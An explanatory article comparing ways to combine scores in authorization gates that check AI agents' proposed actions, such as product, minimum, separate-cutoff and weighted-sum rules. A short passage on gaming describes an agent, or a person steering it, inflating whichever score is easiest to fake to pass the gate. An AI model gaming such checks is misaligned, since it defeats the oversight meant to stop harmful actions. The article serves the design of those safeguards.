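# Conjunctive-product authorization gates for AI decisions: multiplying several factors and refusing below a threshold

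## What it means to multiply factors before allowing an action

An authorization gate checks an action after an AI system proposes it and before it takes effect. Such gates matter most for AI agents, which are programs built on a language model that can send payments, change databases or run commands without a person carrying out each step. A conjunctive-product gate scores the proposed action on several factors, multiplies the scores, and refuses the action if the result falls below a threshold. The word "conjunctive" comes from logic, where a conjunction is true only if all of its parts are true. No settled literature exists under the full name, but psychologists have argued over the formula since the 1970s, and access-control software already contains close variants of it.

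For example, an agent that pays a company's suppliers might propose a payment that the gate scores 0.9 for authority (the agent's mandate covers such payments), 0.9 for evidence (an invoice and a delivery record support it) and 0.3 for reversibility (the bank could probably not get the money back). The average of the three scores is 0.70, and their product is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.3, or 0.243. With a threshold of 0.5, the gate would allow the payment if it averaged the scores but refuse it if it multiplied them.

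### Terms and formulas

The gate scores three conditions, called factors, from 0 (fails completely) to 1 (holds fully): authority, evidence and reversibility. The combined score must reach the threshold, θ, for the gate to allow the action. If the gate averages the scores, two scores of 0.9 make up for one of 0.3, which is called compensation. In a veto, one failed factor causes refusal regardless of the other scores. The gate can err by blocking an action it should have allowed (false refusal) or allowing one it should have blocked (false admission).

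The scores on the n factors are x₁ to xₙ. The table lists the four most common rules and shows whether each allows the payment at θ = 0.5.

| Rule | Allow the action only if | Verdict on the payment |
|---|---|---|
| Product | x₁ × x₂ × … × xₙ ≥ θ | Refuse (0.243) |
| Minimum | min(x₁, …, xₙ) ≥ θ | Refuse (0.3) |
| Separate cutoffs | xᵢ ≥ cᵢ for every factor i | Refuse if the reversibility cutoff is above 0.3 |
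| Weighted sum | w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ ≥ θ, with weights that add up to 1 | Allow with equal weights (0.70) |

Separate cutoffs act as a logical AND, allowing an action only if every factor meets its own cutoff. If every cutoff equals θ, this rule gives the same verdicts as comparing the lowest factor with θ. The weighted sum can also refuse the payment, but only if reversibility carries more than two thirds of the total weight.

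The payment case is a slightly unfair comparison because a threshold of 0.5 is much stricter for a product than for an average. Even three scores of 0.79 multiply to just 0.493. Some of the disagreement between the two rules comes from using the same threshold for both, and the product rule would allow the payment if its threshold were 0.2.

### Conjunctive judgment in decision research

In 1951 the psychologist Clyde Coombs described conjunctive behavior as behavior in which "several attributes are required, each to a minimum degree". This is the rule of separate cutoffs described above. *Probabilistic Subset-Conjunctive Models for Heterogeneous Consumers* (Jedidi and Kohli, 2005) starts from this passage. Robyn Dawes wrote about selecting people on several criteria in 1964. RAND's 1968 survey, *Decisionmaking Among Multiple-Attribute Alternatives*, listed the alternative rules together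 and worked through a simplified choice of weapon system. The rules included satisficing (accept what is good enough), maximin (judge each option by its worst attribute) and additive weighting, which are earlier forms of separate cutoffs, the minimum rule and the weighted sum, respectively.

Personnel selection shows why someone might want a rule that doesn't let strength in one factor offset weakness in another. Ogilvie (1978), in *Situational Influences on Nonlinear Information Processing*, gives the example of applicants for pilot training. No amount of intelligence makes up for poor eyesight, so the selector sets a minimum for eyesight and rejects anyone below it.

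Multiplication entered with Hillel Einhorn's 1970 paper on noncompensatory models. Einhorn wanted to test whether people judge conjunctively, and a rule made of hard cutoffs is awkward to fit to data by regression. He used a smooth function in its place. As Birnbaum (1973), in *The Devil Rides Again*, sets it out for two pieces of information, the function is

Y = a · X₁ᵇ · X₂ᶜ

where Y is the judgment, X₁ and X₂ are the pieces of information, and a, b and c are constants. Taking logarithms turns it into a sum,

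log Y = log a + b log X₁ + c log X₂

which ordinary linear regression can fit. The exponents do the work of weights. Setting a, b and c to 1 gives the plain product of the payment example. The logarithm also explains the resemblance to a cutoff: it falls steeply near zero, so differences among low scores count for far more than differences among high ones. Moving a factor from 0.1 to 0.2 doubles the product, while moving it from 0.8 to 0.9 adds an eighth.

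However, the product only resembles a conjunctive rule. Ogilvie, following Einhorn, calls the function noncompensatory. Birnbaum rejects that label in a footnote, saying that the multiplicative model is compensatory and should not be confused with the conjunctive rule in Coombs's sense. The arithmetic supports Birnbaum. With a product threshold of 0.25, the payment fails because its product is 0.243. If the evidence score rises from 0.9 to 1.0 while reversibility stays at 0.3, the product becomes 0.27 and the payment passes, so better evidence has compensated for poor reversibility. A separate cutoff of 0.5 on reversibility would have refused the payment in both cases. Still, because no score exceeds 1, the product never exceeds its lowest factor, so at θ = 0.5 a factor of 0.3 always leads to refusal.

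It is doubtful whether people judge by multiplying. Einhorn asked 37 people to rank hypothetical jobs, and for 32 of them a multiplicative model correlated better with the rankings than a linear one did. Lewis Goldberg found the reverse for all 29 clinicians who used personality-test profiles to tell neurosis from psychosis. Birnbaum argues that comparing correlations cannot settle the question. He invented a set of ratings that followed a multiplicative rule perfectly, and the linear model correlated with them at 0.930, against 0.899 for Einhorn's multiplicative formula. When the ratings were perfectly additive, the multiplicative formula correlated better, at 0.998 against 0.933.

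Ogilvie's experiments used the same kind of comparison, so they are open to the same doubt. Participants rated 40 job applicants on six numerical cues. Einhorn had argued that conjunctive judgment suits cases where a false positive is a serious mistake. For a gate, a false positive means allowing an action it should have refused. In the first experiment, the multiplicative model fit the judgments as well as the linear one when the instructions stressed that mistakes were serious. In the second, it did so when the instructions described mistakes as minor and the cues had labels. Overall, the linear model described the judgments better. Decision research has given gate designers a vocabulary and a formula, but little reason to think that careful people multiply factors when they judge.

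Einhorn's formula fitted Birnbaum's first set of invented ratings badly because it treats the zero on each scale as a true zero. Once Birnbaum moved the zero points, the fit was perfect. Shifting one factor's scale can change how products rank, whereas it moves every weighted sum by the same amount, which a new threshold can offset. Suppose one action scores 0.9 for authority and 0.2 for reversibility, and another scores 0.5 and 0.4. The products are 0.18 and 0.20, so the second action ranks higher. If every reversibility score were 0.2 higher, the products would be 0.36 and 0.30, and the first action would rank higher. A gate that multiplies therefore needs 0 to mean complete failure on each factor, and a scorer whose lowest grade is 1 out of 5 doesn't meet that requirement.

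The product can also be derived from probability. Jedidi and Kohli study shoppers who accept an item if it satisfies at least t of m criteria, which is the conjunctive rule when t equals m. They then assume that a shopper finds each feature acceptable with some probability, independently of the other features, so under the conjunctive rule the chance that an item passes is the product of those probabilities. On this interpretation, the payment's 0.243 is the chance that all three conditions hold, and θ = 0.5 requires that all three together be more likely to hold than not. This works only if the scores are independent probabilities. A reversibility score of 0.3 might instead mean that the company could recover 30 percent of the money, in which case the product would not be the chance that all three conditions hold.

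### Both families in access control

Designers of software that decides who may open a file or move money have faced the same choice for years. *Zero Trust Architecture*, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in August 2020, describes both kinds of rule. "Zero trust" means that a request isn't trusted just because it comes from inside the organization's own network. A policy engine examines each request, using information about the user, the state of the device, the requirements of the resource and current threats. NIST calls the procedure that turns these inputs into a decision the "trust algorithm."

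A criteria-based trust algorithm grants access only if the request meets every criterion the organization has set for the resource. A score-based algorithm computes a confidence level from weighted inputs and grants access if that level exceeds the resource's threshold. Otherwise, it may refuse the request or grant less access, such as permission to read a file but not change it. NIST does not prescribe a formula for the score. Its description of weighted parts of a whole suggests a sum, though a weighted product would also fit.

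NIST also separates algorithms that judge each request alone from those that consider recent history. Its example is a personnel clerk who normally opens 20 to 30 employee records a day and suddenly asks for more than 100. Each request may be in order, and the pattern is visible only in the history. Similarly, under all four rules in the table above, a gate that scores one payment at a time doesn't account for earlier payments unless one of the factors measures them. NIST also warns that new deployments will deny requests they should approve, and it expects a "tuning" phase in which administrators adjust criteria or weights.

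Some products offer both vetoes and averaging. Ping Identity's *Combining algorithms*, a documentation page for its PingAuthorize policy engine, lists several ways to combine the decisions of separate rules. One option is "A single deny will override any permit decisions". Another uses a weighted average. Each rule has a weight between 0 and 100, which the engine adds if the rule permits the request and subtracts if the rule denies it. The engine then divides the total by the number of rules and permits the request if the result reaches the threshold.

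Suppose the authority and evidence rules permit the payment, the reversibility rule denies it, and each rule has a weight of 50. The total is 50 + 50 − 50 = 50, and the average is 16.7. With a threshold of 10, the engine permits the payment, whereas the single-deny option would have refused it. If the reversibility rule's weight is raised to 100, the total falls to zero and the engine refuses the payment. An administrator can therefore give one rule something close to a veto within an average, but has to work out the weights and redo them whenever someone adds a rule. Neither option multiplies anything, and both take only a permit or a denial from each rule.

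### Why designers want every factor to hold

Published gates for AI agents mostly use a logical AND or a minimum. A few use the geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product (0.62 for the payment), and even fewer use the pure product. The usual arguments for requiring factors jointly were therefore made for other rules, and each needs checking before it is used to support the product.

The Open Agent Passport, which *Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) presents as an open specification, is a typical AND gate. The agent holds a signed credential that lists what it may do and within what limits, for example $5,000 per transaction and $25,000 per day. Before any tool call runs, the software checks that the credential is active and covers the capability, that a policy for that capability exists, and that whoever registered the agent has passed enough identity verification. Then it checks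 the policy's rules one by one. At the first failure, it denies the call and gives a reason code, such as one for an exceeded limit. The gate computes no score, so it denies a payment in a forbidden currency even if the amount is small.

The main argument for such designs is that nothing should offset a failed safety condition. *Trust Is Not a Score* (Zabolotnii, 2026) draws a contrast with older research on consumer choice, where compensation describes what someone prefers, whereas among safety conditions it lets "a satisfied condition" license "a violated one". An AND gate always meets this requirement if it checks the right conditions. A product meets it fully only for a score of zero, and otherwise only for scores below θ.

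Designers also value refusals that someone can explain. Lavi (2026) argues in *The Pre-Action Legitimacy Gap in AI Systems* that an AND gate blocks an action because a requirement failed, not merely because a score was low. Even then, the explanation may be incomplete. Ping Identity describes a bank that denies transactions for a large amount, an unusual location, a new device or an odd hour, with a stated reason for each. By default the engine stops at the first denial, so an analyst sees one reason when there may have been four, unless the administrator sets it to evaluate every rule. Refusals from a product gate are harder to explain because they can occur when no single condition has failed. For example, three scores of 0.75 multiply to 0.42, which is a refusal at θ = 0.5. The gate can report which factor was lowest, but that does not identify a cause.

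The remaining argument is about gaming. With a weighted sum, an agent, or a person steering it, may gain by inflating whichever score is easiest to inflate, without improving what the score stands for. Under a joint requirement, inflating a score that was already good achieves little. For the payment at θ = 0.5, a perfect evidence score would raise the product only from 0.243 to 0.27. But raising the reversibility score from 0.3 to 0.62 would be enough for the payment to pass. The gate's protection therefore depends on how hard the weakest factor is to fake, which no formula for combining the scores can determine.

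## How the product compares with the minimum, separate cutoffs and the average

The product never exceeds its lowest factor, so the product rule is at least as strict as the minimum rule at the same threshold. Any action whose product reaches θ has every factor at θ or above, but having every factor at θ or above doesn't guarantee that the product reaches θ. For example, three factors of 0.6 all clear a threshold of 0.5, but their product is 0.216.

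A weak factor must score higher to pass the product threshold θ when other factors are weak too. If all n factors are equal, each must reach θ^(1/n). For θ = 0.5, that is 0.707 with two factors, 0.794 with three and 0.933 with ten. If only one factor is weak and the others score 1, it only has to reach θ. Scores of (1, 1, 0.5) therefore multiply to 0.5 and pass, while (0.79, 0.79, 0.79) gives 0.493 and fails. The minimum rule would rank these two actions in the opposite order.

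Taking logarithms explains why the product still allows compensation. The rule becomes

(−ln x₁) + (−ln x₂) + … + (−ln xₙ) ≤ −ln θ

so each factor has a cost, −ln x, and the gate allows the action if the total cost stays within a budget of −ln θ. At θ = 0.5 the budget is 0.693. A score of 0.9 costs 0.105, a score of 0.79 costs 0.236, and a score of 0.5 costs the whole 0.693. Savings on one factor pay for weakness in another, just as in a weighted sum. But a cost can't fall below zero, so there is a limit to what the other factors can save. The reversibility score of 0.3 in the payment example costs 1.204, which breaks the budget even if authority and evidence are perfect.

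In a product, factors compensate for each other proportionally. If reversibility falls by half, another factor has to double to make up for it, which is possible only if that factor was at 0.5 or lower. High scores have little room to rise, so they can offset only a small drop in another factor.

### What happens as the number of factors grows

Suppose that each factor is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1, independently of the others. The cost −ln x then follows an exponential distribution with mean 1, and the total of n such costs follows a gamma distribution. The chance that the total stays within the budget, which is the share of actions the gate admits, is

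1 − θ · Σ (−ln θ)ᵏ / k!, with k running from 0 to n − 1.

The table gives this share for θ = 0.5 next to the shares for the minimum, the geometric mean and the average.

| Number of factors | Product | Minimum | Geometric mean | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 15% | 25% | 40% | 50% |
| 3 | 3% | 12.5% | 34% | 50% |
| 5 | 0.08% | 3% | 27% | 50% |

Real proposals' scores aren't uniformly distributed. A competent agent's actions should mostly score near the top, so the gate will admit far more of them. Adding factors still makes the gate stricter, but more slowly. If every factor scores 0.95, an action passes at θ = 0.5 with 13 factors (0.513) and fails with 14 (0.488). If a team keeps adding checks without lowering θ, the gate will eventually refuse routine work.

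Lowering θ admits more actions with mediocre scores on every factor, but it also reduces the lowest score the gate accepts on any one factor. With three uniform factors, the product admits the same 12.5% of actions as the minimum rule if θ falls to 0.295. To admit half of all actions, as the average does at 0.5, θ would have to fall to 0.069, and an action with scores of (1, 1, 0.07) would pass.

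The product also becomes stricter when two factors measure the same thing. If a gate reads one invoice twice, under two names, an evidence score of 0.7 counts as 0.49, while the minimum doesn't change. Gilda and Gilda (2026), in *Position*, express this algebraically. The product and the minimum are both t-norms, the usual extensions of logical AND to degrees of truth, and the minimum is the only continuous t-norm that gives x when it combines x with itself. Overlap between factors has larger consequences once the scores contain errors, which a later section covers.

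### Geometric means and exponent weights

Taking the nth root of the product, which gives the geometric mean, corrects for the number of factors. Three scores of 0.7 have a product of 0.343 but a geometric mean of 0.7. However, this correction gives up most of the plain product's protection against a single low score. Requiring a plain product of at least 0.5 keeps every factor at or above 0.5. Requiring a geometric mean of at least 0.5 from three factors only requires a product of 0.5³, or 0.125, so one factor can be as low as 0.125 if the others are 1. With ten factors, it can be as low as about 0.001.

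Gilda and Gilda imagine a language model that scores 0.92 for reasoning, 0.41 for factuality, 0.95 for fluency and 0.88 for coherence. Its average is 0.79 and its minimum is 0.41, and they argue that the average hides the failure that matters most. The product of the scores is 0.32. Their geometric mean is 0.75, much closer to the average than to the minimum, so a gate that required a geometric mean of at least 0.7 would let this model through.

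The average, the geometric mean and the minimum are all generalised means. *Conditions and methods for creating composite indices of sustainable and inclusive wellbeing* (2026), a review of such formulas, compares them by elasticity of substitution, a measure from economics of how easily one quantity can replace another. The elasticity is infinite for the average, 1 for the geometric mean and 0 for the minimum. According to the review, the geometric mean works as a veto only when a score is exactly zero.

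Designers can also give each factor an exponent as its weight, with the weights adding up to 1. The floor for a factor with weight w is then θ^(1/w). At θ = 0.5, a weight of 0.5 gives a floor of 0.25, and a weight of 0.2 gives a floor of 0.03. To refuse every action whose reversibility is below 0.4, reversibility would need about 76 percent of the total weight, leaving little for authority and evidence. So a factor can't have a strong veto and a modest influence on ordinary cases at the same time. (A weighted sum ties the two together in its own way, and *One Gate Is Not Enough* (2026) gives the exact threshold at which it loses the veto.)

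Exponents that don't add up to 1 can mix the two behaviors. *VAHBench* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2026) scores AI agents that turn a written brief into a short drama series. The completeness of the video has an exponent of 1, so the total can never exceed it. Three measures of quality and one of process each have an exponent of 1/4. Any score below 0.05 counts as 0.05, and 0.05 to the power of 1/4 is 0.47, so an agent that fails completely on one of these four loses only about half of its total.

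Small floors like this one are common because the logarithm of zero is undefined, but they can accidentally remove a veto. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), a reference architecture for systems of agents, combines confidence scores by a weighted geometric mean and puts a small positive constant under each, so that one zero doesn't make the whole result zero. It doesn't specify the constant. With a constant of 0.01 and ten equally weighted scores, nine perfect scores and one zero would give 0.63, which passes at θ = 0.5. With four equally weighted scores, one zero would limit the result to at most 0.32, and the gate would refuse.

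### Scales, zeros and missing scores

Multiplying scores requires a scale with a true zero, so the choice of scale can decide the verdict. Suppose a reviewer grades three factors from 1 to 5 and gives each a 4. Dividing by 5 converts each grade to 0.8, and the product is 0.512, which passes at θ = 0.5. Mapping 1 to 0 and 5 to 1 converts each grade to 0.75, and the product is 0.42, which fails.

A relative scale makes this worse. *The Token Efficiency Index* (Wong, Das and Dhami, 2026) compares how efficiently 39 organizations spend money on AI. On each metric the best organization gets 1 and the worst gets 0, however small the gap between them. The baseline score averages the metrics, so a zero on one metric removes at most a third of the total. Multiplying the metrics would give a total of zero to any organization that came last on one of them, even if its result was respectable.

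Multiplying one factor's scale by a constant doesn't change the ranking, because it multiplies every product by the same amount. Ng, Lim and colleagues (2025) chose a weighted geometric mean for this reason in *PRISM*. Their score, FACET, helps a company choose among configurations of a system that searches financial documents. It combines three ratios: a latency limit divided by the actual latency, a cost limit divided by the actual cost, and the actual ranking quality divided by a quality floor.

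But the quality floor is a constant too, so changing it can't change the ranking either. The configuration that ran gpt-oss-120b had a quality of 0.658 and came first with a score of 3.195. It still came first when Ng and colleagues raised the floor from 0.65 to 0.715, which it doesn't meet, and loosened the other two limits by 10 percent. It costs so little that its cost ratio is 30. By the same formula, its quality could fall to about 0.065 and the total would still be 1, the level at which FACET counts the requirements as met overall. The product rule guarantees a minimum for each factor only if every factor is capped at 1, and FACET has no such cap. Ng and colleagues do tell readers with a hard limit on one measure to look at that measure directly.

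The minimum also has a scale problem, because it compares factors with one another. Gilda and Gilda ranked 54 language models on ten tests from a public leaderboard, once by average and once by lowest score, and the two top fives had no model in common. They take this as a sign of how much an average conceals. However, one of the tests that set the lowest scores was machine translation, at 0.26 on BLEU, which measures word overlap and stays well below 1 even for good translations. The minimum therefore partly reflected which test had the harshest scale. Separate cutoffs avoid this because each is in its own factor's units.

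The result can also depend on how the gate treats a factor that has no score. Suppose θ = 0.5 and the payment has 0.9 for authority and 0.9 for evidence, but its reversibility is unknown. Entering 1 for reversibility, or leaving it out, gives 0.81 and the payment passes. Entering 0.5 gives 0.405 and the payment fails, as it does with 0. Wong and colleagues assign a neutral 0.5 to any metric on which all organizations are equal, which suits an average. In a product with this threshold, a factor of 0.5 leads to refusal unless every other factor is 1.

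Leaving out an unmeasured factor rewards ignorance. The payment fails with its true reversibility of 0.3, so an agent would do better with no reversibility score. Zhang and colleagues drop whatever they couldn't measure and spread its exponent over the remaining factors, but they warn against ranking these partial scores directly against complete ones. A gate has to allow or refuse, so it can't just attach a warning to the score as a benchmark can. If a factor is supposed to have a veto, the only way to preserve that veto when the score is missing is to refuse or send the case to a person.

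### Three published choices and the reasons for them

The next three designs score a piece of reasoning, an agent's level of permission and an agent's fitness for release. None of them gates individual actions, but the same algebra applies to gates that do.

In *A Reference-Free Score for Detecting Silent Reasoning Failures in Large Language Models*, Shukla, Mishra and colleagues (2026) try to detect correct mathematical answers reached through wrong reasoning. They score whether the steps are valid, whether the steps support the answer, whether repeated attempts reach the same answer, and whether the attempts that agree also reason alike. To choose a formula for combining these scores, they hold three at 0.9 and let the fourth fall to zero. The average falls only to about 0.68. The minimum falls to zero, but it depends on a single estimate that may be badly calibrated. They choose the weighted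 geometric mean because it also falls to zero and, in their view, does so smoothly.

Shukla and colleagues' case against the average is sound, but their case against the minimum is weaker. With the fourth score at 0.1, the geometric mean is 0.52, so a component that has nearly failed would still pass at θ = 0.5. They call the formula non-compensatory, the label that Birnbaum rejected for Einhorn's multiplicative model. The geometric mean is also more sensitive than the minimum to errors in the weakest score when that score is below about 0.14. For example, when the fourth score rises from 0.01 to 0.02, the minimum rises by 0.01 and the geometric mean by 0.055.

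They also derive the formula from axioms. The score must be continuous, rise with each component, fall to zero if any component does, and equal 1 if all of them do. A 1 percent change in a given component must also change the score by a fixed percentage. This last requirement almost entirely determines the formula, since it amounts to defining the score as a product of powers. Someone who prefers the minimum would reject it. The plain product, with all exponents set to 1, also satisfies the axioms, so the derivation gives no reason to take the root.

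Shukla and colleagues' score for valid steps blends the geometric mean with the minimum so that one fatal step counts heavily. The geometric mean alone can hide such a step. In a chain of 20 steps, 19 scores of 0.95 and one of 0.05 have a geometric mean of 0.82.

Shukla and colleagues' system abstains when evidence is missing. One component edits the reasoning to see whether the answer changes, and the system gives no verdict without at least two valid edits. In their planning figures, which assume that 55 percent of attempted edits are valid, three attempts would leave 42.5 percent of cases without a verdict and five would leave 13.1 percent. They intend to test the geometric mean against the average, the minimum and a learned formula, but have not yet run the comparison.

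*The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (Baxi, 2026) proposes using the minimum. Agents earn permission to trade, sign contracts or delegate work in tiers. Adversarial tests score how well an agent obeys constraints, resists fabricated facts, and handles ethical dilemmas under pressure. Each score qualifies the agent for a tier, and the agent gets the lowest of the three. Because every test has its own threshold for every tier, this works as a set of separate cutoffs.

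Baxi gives two reasons for using the minimum. Results on the tests correlate at less than 0.15, so a strong result on one doesn't predict a strong result on another. Permissions are also discrete, because "a 73%-authorized agent is operationally meaningless". Neither reason applies only to the minimum. Comparing a score with a threshold gives a yes or a no whatever formula produced the score. Low correlation is a good reason to run every test, but if the scores are probabilities, independence also justifies multiplying them. A product would also stop the agent in Baxi's example, which has perfect resistance to fabrication but no respect for constraints.

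A strong result can also offset a weak one within a single score. Resistance to fabrication is an average of two measures, so an agent that accepts every fabrication can still get 0.5 if it is perfect on the other measure. The score for ethical dilemmas is a product of one yes-or-no condition and three graded measures. In Baxi's earlier tests of seven models, o3 and GPT-5 reasoned best but scored 0.468 and 0.458, below the pass mark of 0.5. If the condition is met, three measures of 0.77 each give a score of about 0.46, so a model can fail without doing badly on any one measure.

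The minimum has an advantage when a system applies the rule repeatedly. Baxi reduces all of an agent's scores by a common percentage as its certification ages. A 10 percent reduction lowers the minimum by 10 percent but would lower a product of three scores by 27 percent. For work that passes along a chain of agents, Baxi uses the lowest tier in the chain, so adding another equally good agent changes nothing. That choice is debatable, because if five agents each succeed independently with a probability of 0.9, the chain succeeds with a probability of only 0.59, while the minimum is still 0.9. Baxi proves several properties of the design under idealized assumptions and leaves empirical tests to future work.

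*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) grades audits of AI agents from 0 to 3 on three axes and tests how well the product, minimum and average of the grades rank the 64 possible combinations by the faults an audit would detect. The rank correlation with average detection was 0.88 for the product, 0.86 for the minimum and 0.78 for the average. For the worst-detected class of fault, the correlations were closer, at 0.71, 0.69 and 0.68. Detection in that class was 1.3% for audits with a zero on one axis and 30.7% for the rest, and an average can still be high despite such a zero. The product's lead over the minimum is too small to decide which to use, particularly as it comes from enumerated combinations rather than audits in the field.

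The last of the three designs adds a cap. Bousetouane (2026), in *Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith*, rates an agent's readiness for release from 0 to 100 on its behavior under test, the quality of its instructions and tools, evidence of compliance, and governance (who owns, monitors and can roll back the agent). The rating is a weighted geometric mean of the four. Bousetouane argues that this limits how far high scores can offset low ones but doesn't prevent it, so a separate rule has to deal with critical defects. If the agent has broken a hard rule, such as a ban on a particular use, its score can't exceed 64, one point below the threshold for review. Missing evidence also triggers a blocking cap.

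The algebra supports the need for the cap, since with equal weights, three scores of 100 and a governance score of 18 give 65.1, enough for review. However, the cap made no difference in the published validation. Bousetouane tested twelve configurations, scoring each on 25 test turns and using ten different turns to decide whether it passed or failed. Eight failed, and six of these had broken a hard rule. The highest score among the six was 56.78, already below the cap, so the cap changed none of the scores. Bousetouane nonetheless reports that the cap raised the AUC, the chance that a passing configuration outscores a failing one, from 0.97 to 0.98, a difference the listed scores can't produce.

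The lowest of the four scores is 52.04 or less in every failing configuration and 72 or more in every passing one, so a minimum rule with a threshold of 65 classifies all twelve correctly. The index rates two of the failing configurations, with totals of 69.95 and 80.00, as ready with caveats, and a plain average would also have put both above 65. The behavior score alone separates passes from failures perfectly, yet Bousetouane gives it an AUC of only 0.80 in a comparison of simpler predictors, so the reported comparisons don't match the listed scores. Twelve configurations are far too few to show that the minimum is better in general, but they give no reason to prefer the geometric mean.

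### Adding cutoffs to a score

Bousetouane's index combines cutoffs for defects that nothing may offset with a score for the rest. Other designers attach cutoffs to an average. *AgentAudit* (2026) computes a weighted sum of ten scores from 0 to 100 and caps it at 30 if security, tool faithfulness or execution integrity scores 29.9 or less. Together, these three carry 22 percent of the default weight. An agent with 30 on each of them and 100 on everything else gets 84.6, but if one of the three drops to 29.9, the total drops to 30. Any cutoff creates a sudden drop, but this one is oddly large because an agent can score 30 on all three critical measures and still have an excellent-looking total.

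Roy, Praharaj and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic-ZTA*, build the policy engine of NIST's zero-trust architecture out of AI agents. The agents that check identity, certificates and threats can each refuse a request outright. If none of those consulted refuses, the engine averages the trust scores of all responding agents, weighted by each agent's self-reported confidence. It then compares the average with a threshold of 0.70 for less sensitive parts of the network or 0.85 for more sensitive ones.

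In the worked example, a drone asks to write to a classified network, and four agents give it a perfect score with confidences of 0.95, 0.70, 0.70 and 0.95. If the agent that checks the drone's software had instead given it a 0 with the same confidence of 0.70, the average would be 0.79, and the request would fail a threshold of 0.85 but pass one of 0.70. If that agent's confidence were 0.30, the average would be 0.90 and the request would pass at every threshold. A low-confidence warning from a supporting agent therefore has very little effect, which seems backwards for a safety check. The engine also refuses if none of the agents with a veto responds, but if only one of them fails to respond, the others' responses are enough.

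When a system combines a score with separate cutoffs, the cutoffs may determine nearly all the results. *AgentStripes* (2026) gives AI agents a maturity level based on a score and on gates for basics, safety and demonstrated behavior. Among 30 software repositories, a gate determined the level in 29 and the score in one. Relaxing the safety gate by one rating point changed the level of 13. Anyone tuning such a system would do better to work on the cutoffs than on the scoring formula.

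A product gate can also set a floor for each factor, allowing an action only if every factor reaches its floor and the product reaches θ. The floors limit how low any one factor can be, and θ limits the combined weakness of all of them, so the two kinds of strictness can be adjusted more independently. However, designers then have to choose and justify the floors as well as θ.

### Five cases under five rules

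The rules can be compared fairly only if their thresholds are similarly strict. With the settings below, each rule would admit about 12 percent of actions if the three factors were independent and uniformly distributed.

- Product: at least 0.30.
- Minimum: at least 0.50.
- Separate cutoffs: 0.6 for authority, 0.5 for evidence and 0.4 for reversibility.
- Average (a weighted sum with equal weights): at least 0.70.
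- Hybrid: every factor at least 0.4, and a product of at least 0.30.

| Authority, evidence, reversibility | Product | Minimum | Separate cutoffs | Average | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.3 (the supplier payment) | Refuse (0.24) | Refuse | Refuse | Allow (0.70) | Refuse |
| 1, 1, 0.35 | Allow (0.35) | Refuse | Refuse | Allow (0.78) | Refuse |
| 0.65, 0.65, 0.65 | Refuse (0.27) | Allow | Allow | Refuse (0.65) | Refuse |
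| 0.55, 0.9, 0.9 | Allow (0.45) | Allow | Refuse | Allow (0.78) | Allow |
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.45 | Allow (0.36) | Refuse | Allow | Allow (0.75) | Allow |

No two rules agree on all five cases, although they are about equally strict overall. The product agrees with the average in four cases and with the minimum in only two. Only separate cutoffs refuse the action with weak authority (0.55) while allowing one with even weaker reversibility (0.45), because only they are designed to treat the factors differently. The hybrid differs from the product in one case, where it refuses an action with a reversibility of 0.35 that the product allows because two other scores are perfect.

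Which column is right depends on what the scores represent and how serious each kind of mistake is. Algebra can't determine either, or show whether the factors are the right ones. Wong and colleagues count every use of an expensive model as inefficient, even when the task needed one, and acknowledge that this may overstate waste. No way of combining the metrics would correct that. Similarly, if a fraudster has replaced the supplier's bank details in the company's records, the payment might still score 0.95 for authority, 0.95 for evidence and 0.7 for reversibility. All five rules would allow it, because none of the three factors covers who owns the account.

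## When a weighted score lets a failed condition through

If the supplier payment scored 0 for reversibility instead of 0.3, its average would be 0.6, and a gate that averages would still allow it at θ = 0.5. Whether the fault lies in adding the scores or only in setting the threshold too low is disputed. Lavi argues that no weighted sum can protect a required condition. Two later papers show that some weighted sums can, and state exactly when.

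### Lavi's theorem and the account suspension

Lavi compares two systems. The first, Right-to-Act, is an AND rule in which each required condition either holds (1) or fails (0). The second is a weighted sum of signals between 0 and 1, with weights that can't be negative but needn't add up to 1.

Lavi proves that the two systems are not equivalent by constructing an action that fails one required condition but scores so well on the other signals that the weighted sum still reaches θ. The scoring system therefore allows the action, while the AND rule refuses it. In a corollary titled "No weighting repair", Lavi adds that no choice of weights can solve the problem unless someone turns the score into an explicit system of hard constraints.

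The proof has a gap. Since no signal can exceed 1, the other signals can contribute at most the sum of their weights. If the threshold θ is higher than that sum, the action in the proof can't exist. The theorem therefore depends on θ, which Lavi leaves unrestricted.

In Lavi's example, an online platform's AI system proposes to disable a user's account immediately. The system has four signals: repeated automated flags, similarity to known malicious patterns, high model confidence and earlier suspicious activity. Their weighted sum reaches the threshold, so the platform disables the account. But nobody has verified the context, and a compromised device or coordinated reports from other users might have produced the same signals. A Right-to-Act gate that required verified context would escalate the case or ask for more information.

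The problem in this example is a missing factor. None of the four signals measures whether anyone has checked the context, so an AND gate using only those signals would also have disabled the account. The weighted sum would have prevented the suspension if the platform had added context as a fifth signal, weighted all five equally and set θ above 0.8.

### The threshold that preserves every veto

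An early draft of Besanson's *One Gate Is Not Enough* claimed, much as Lavi does, that if a score rises with every factor and at least one action can pass, then some action with a failed factor can also pass. A reviewer refuted this with a counterexample that has three factors, each with a weight of 1, and a threshold of 2.5. Three perfect scores total 3 and pass, but if any factor is 0, the other two total at most 2 and the gate refuses.

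The same example contradicts Lavi's corollary, because this gate fits Lavi's definition of a scoring system and preserves every veto. Lavi could reply that such a high threshold turns the score into a system of hard constraints. But that would make the corollary circular, because it would exclude any weighted sum that protects a condition. The gate also still lets scores above zero compensate for one another. It allows (1, 1, 0.5), which totals 2.5, and refuses (0.8, 0.8, 0.8), which totals 2.4.

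Besanson replaced the refuted claim with an exact condition. Let W be the sum of all the weights. If factor j scores 0, the total can't exceed W − wⱼ. The largest of these limits comes from leaving out the factor with the smallest weight:

L* = W − min(w₁, …, wₙ)

A weighted sum can admit an action with a failed factor if and only if θ ≤ L*. If θ ≤ L*, an action that scores 0 on the factor with the smallest weight and 1 on everything else has a total of L*, so it passes. If θ > L*, every action that scores 0 on any factor has a total of L* or less, so it fails.

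When the weights add up to 1, θ must be higher than 1 minus the smallest weight. With equal weights, that means above 0.67 for three factors, above 0.8 for five and above 0.9 for ten. If one factor has a weight of 0.05, θ must be above 0.95, so the least important factor determines how strict the gate must be.

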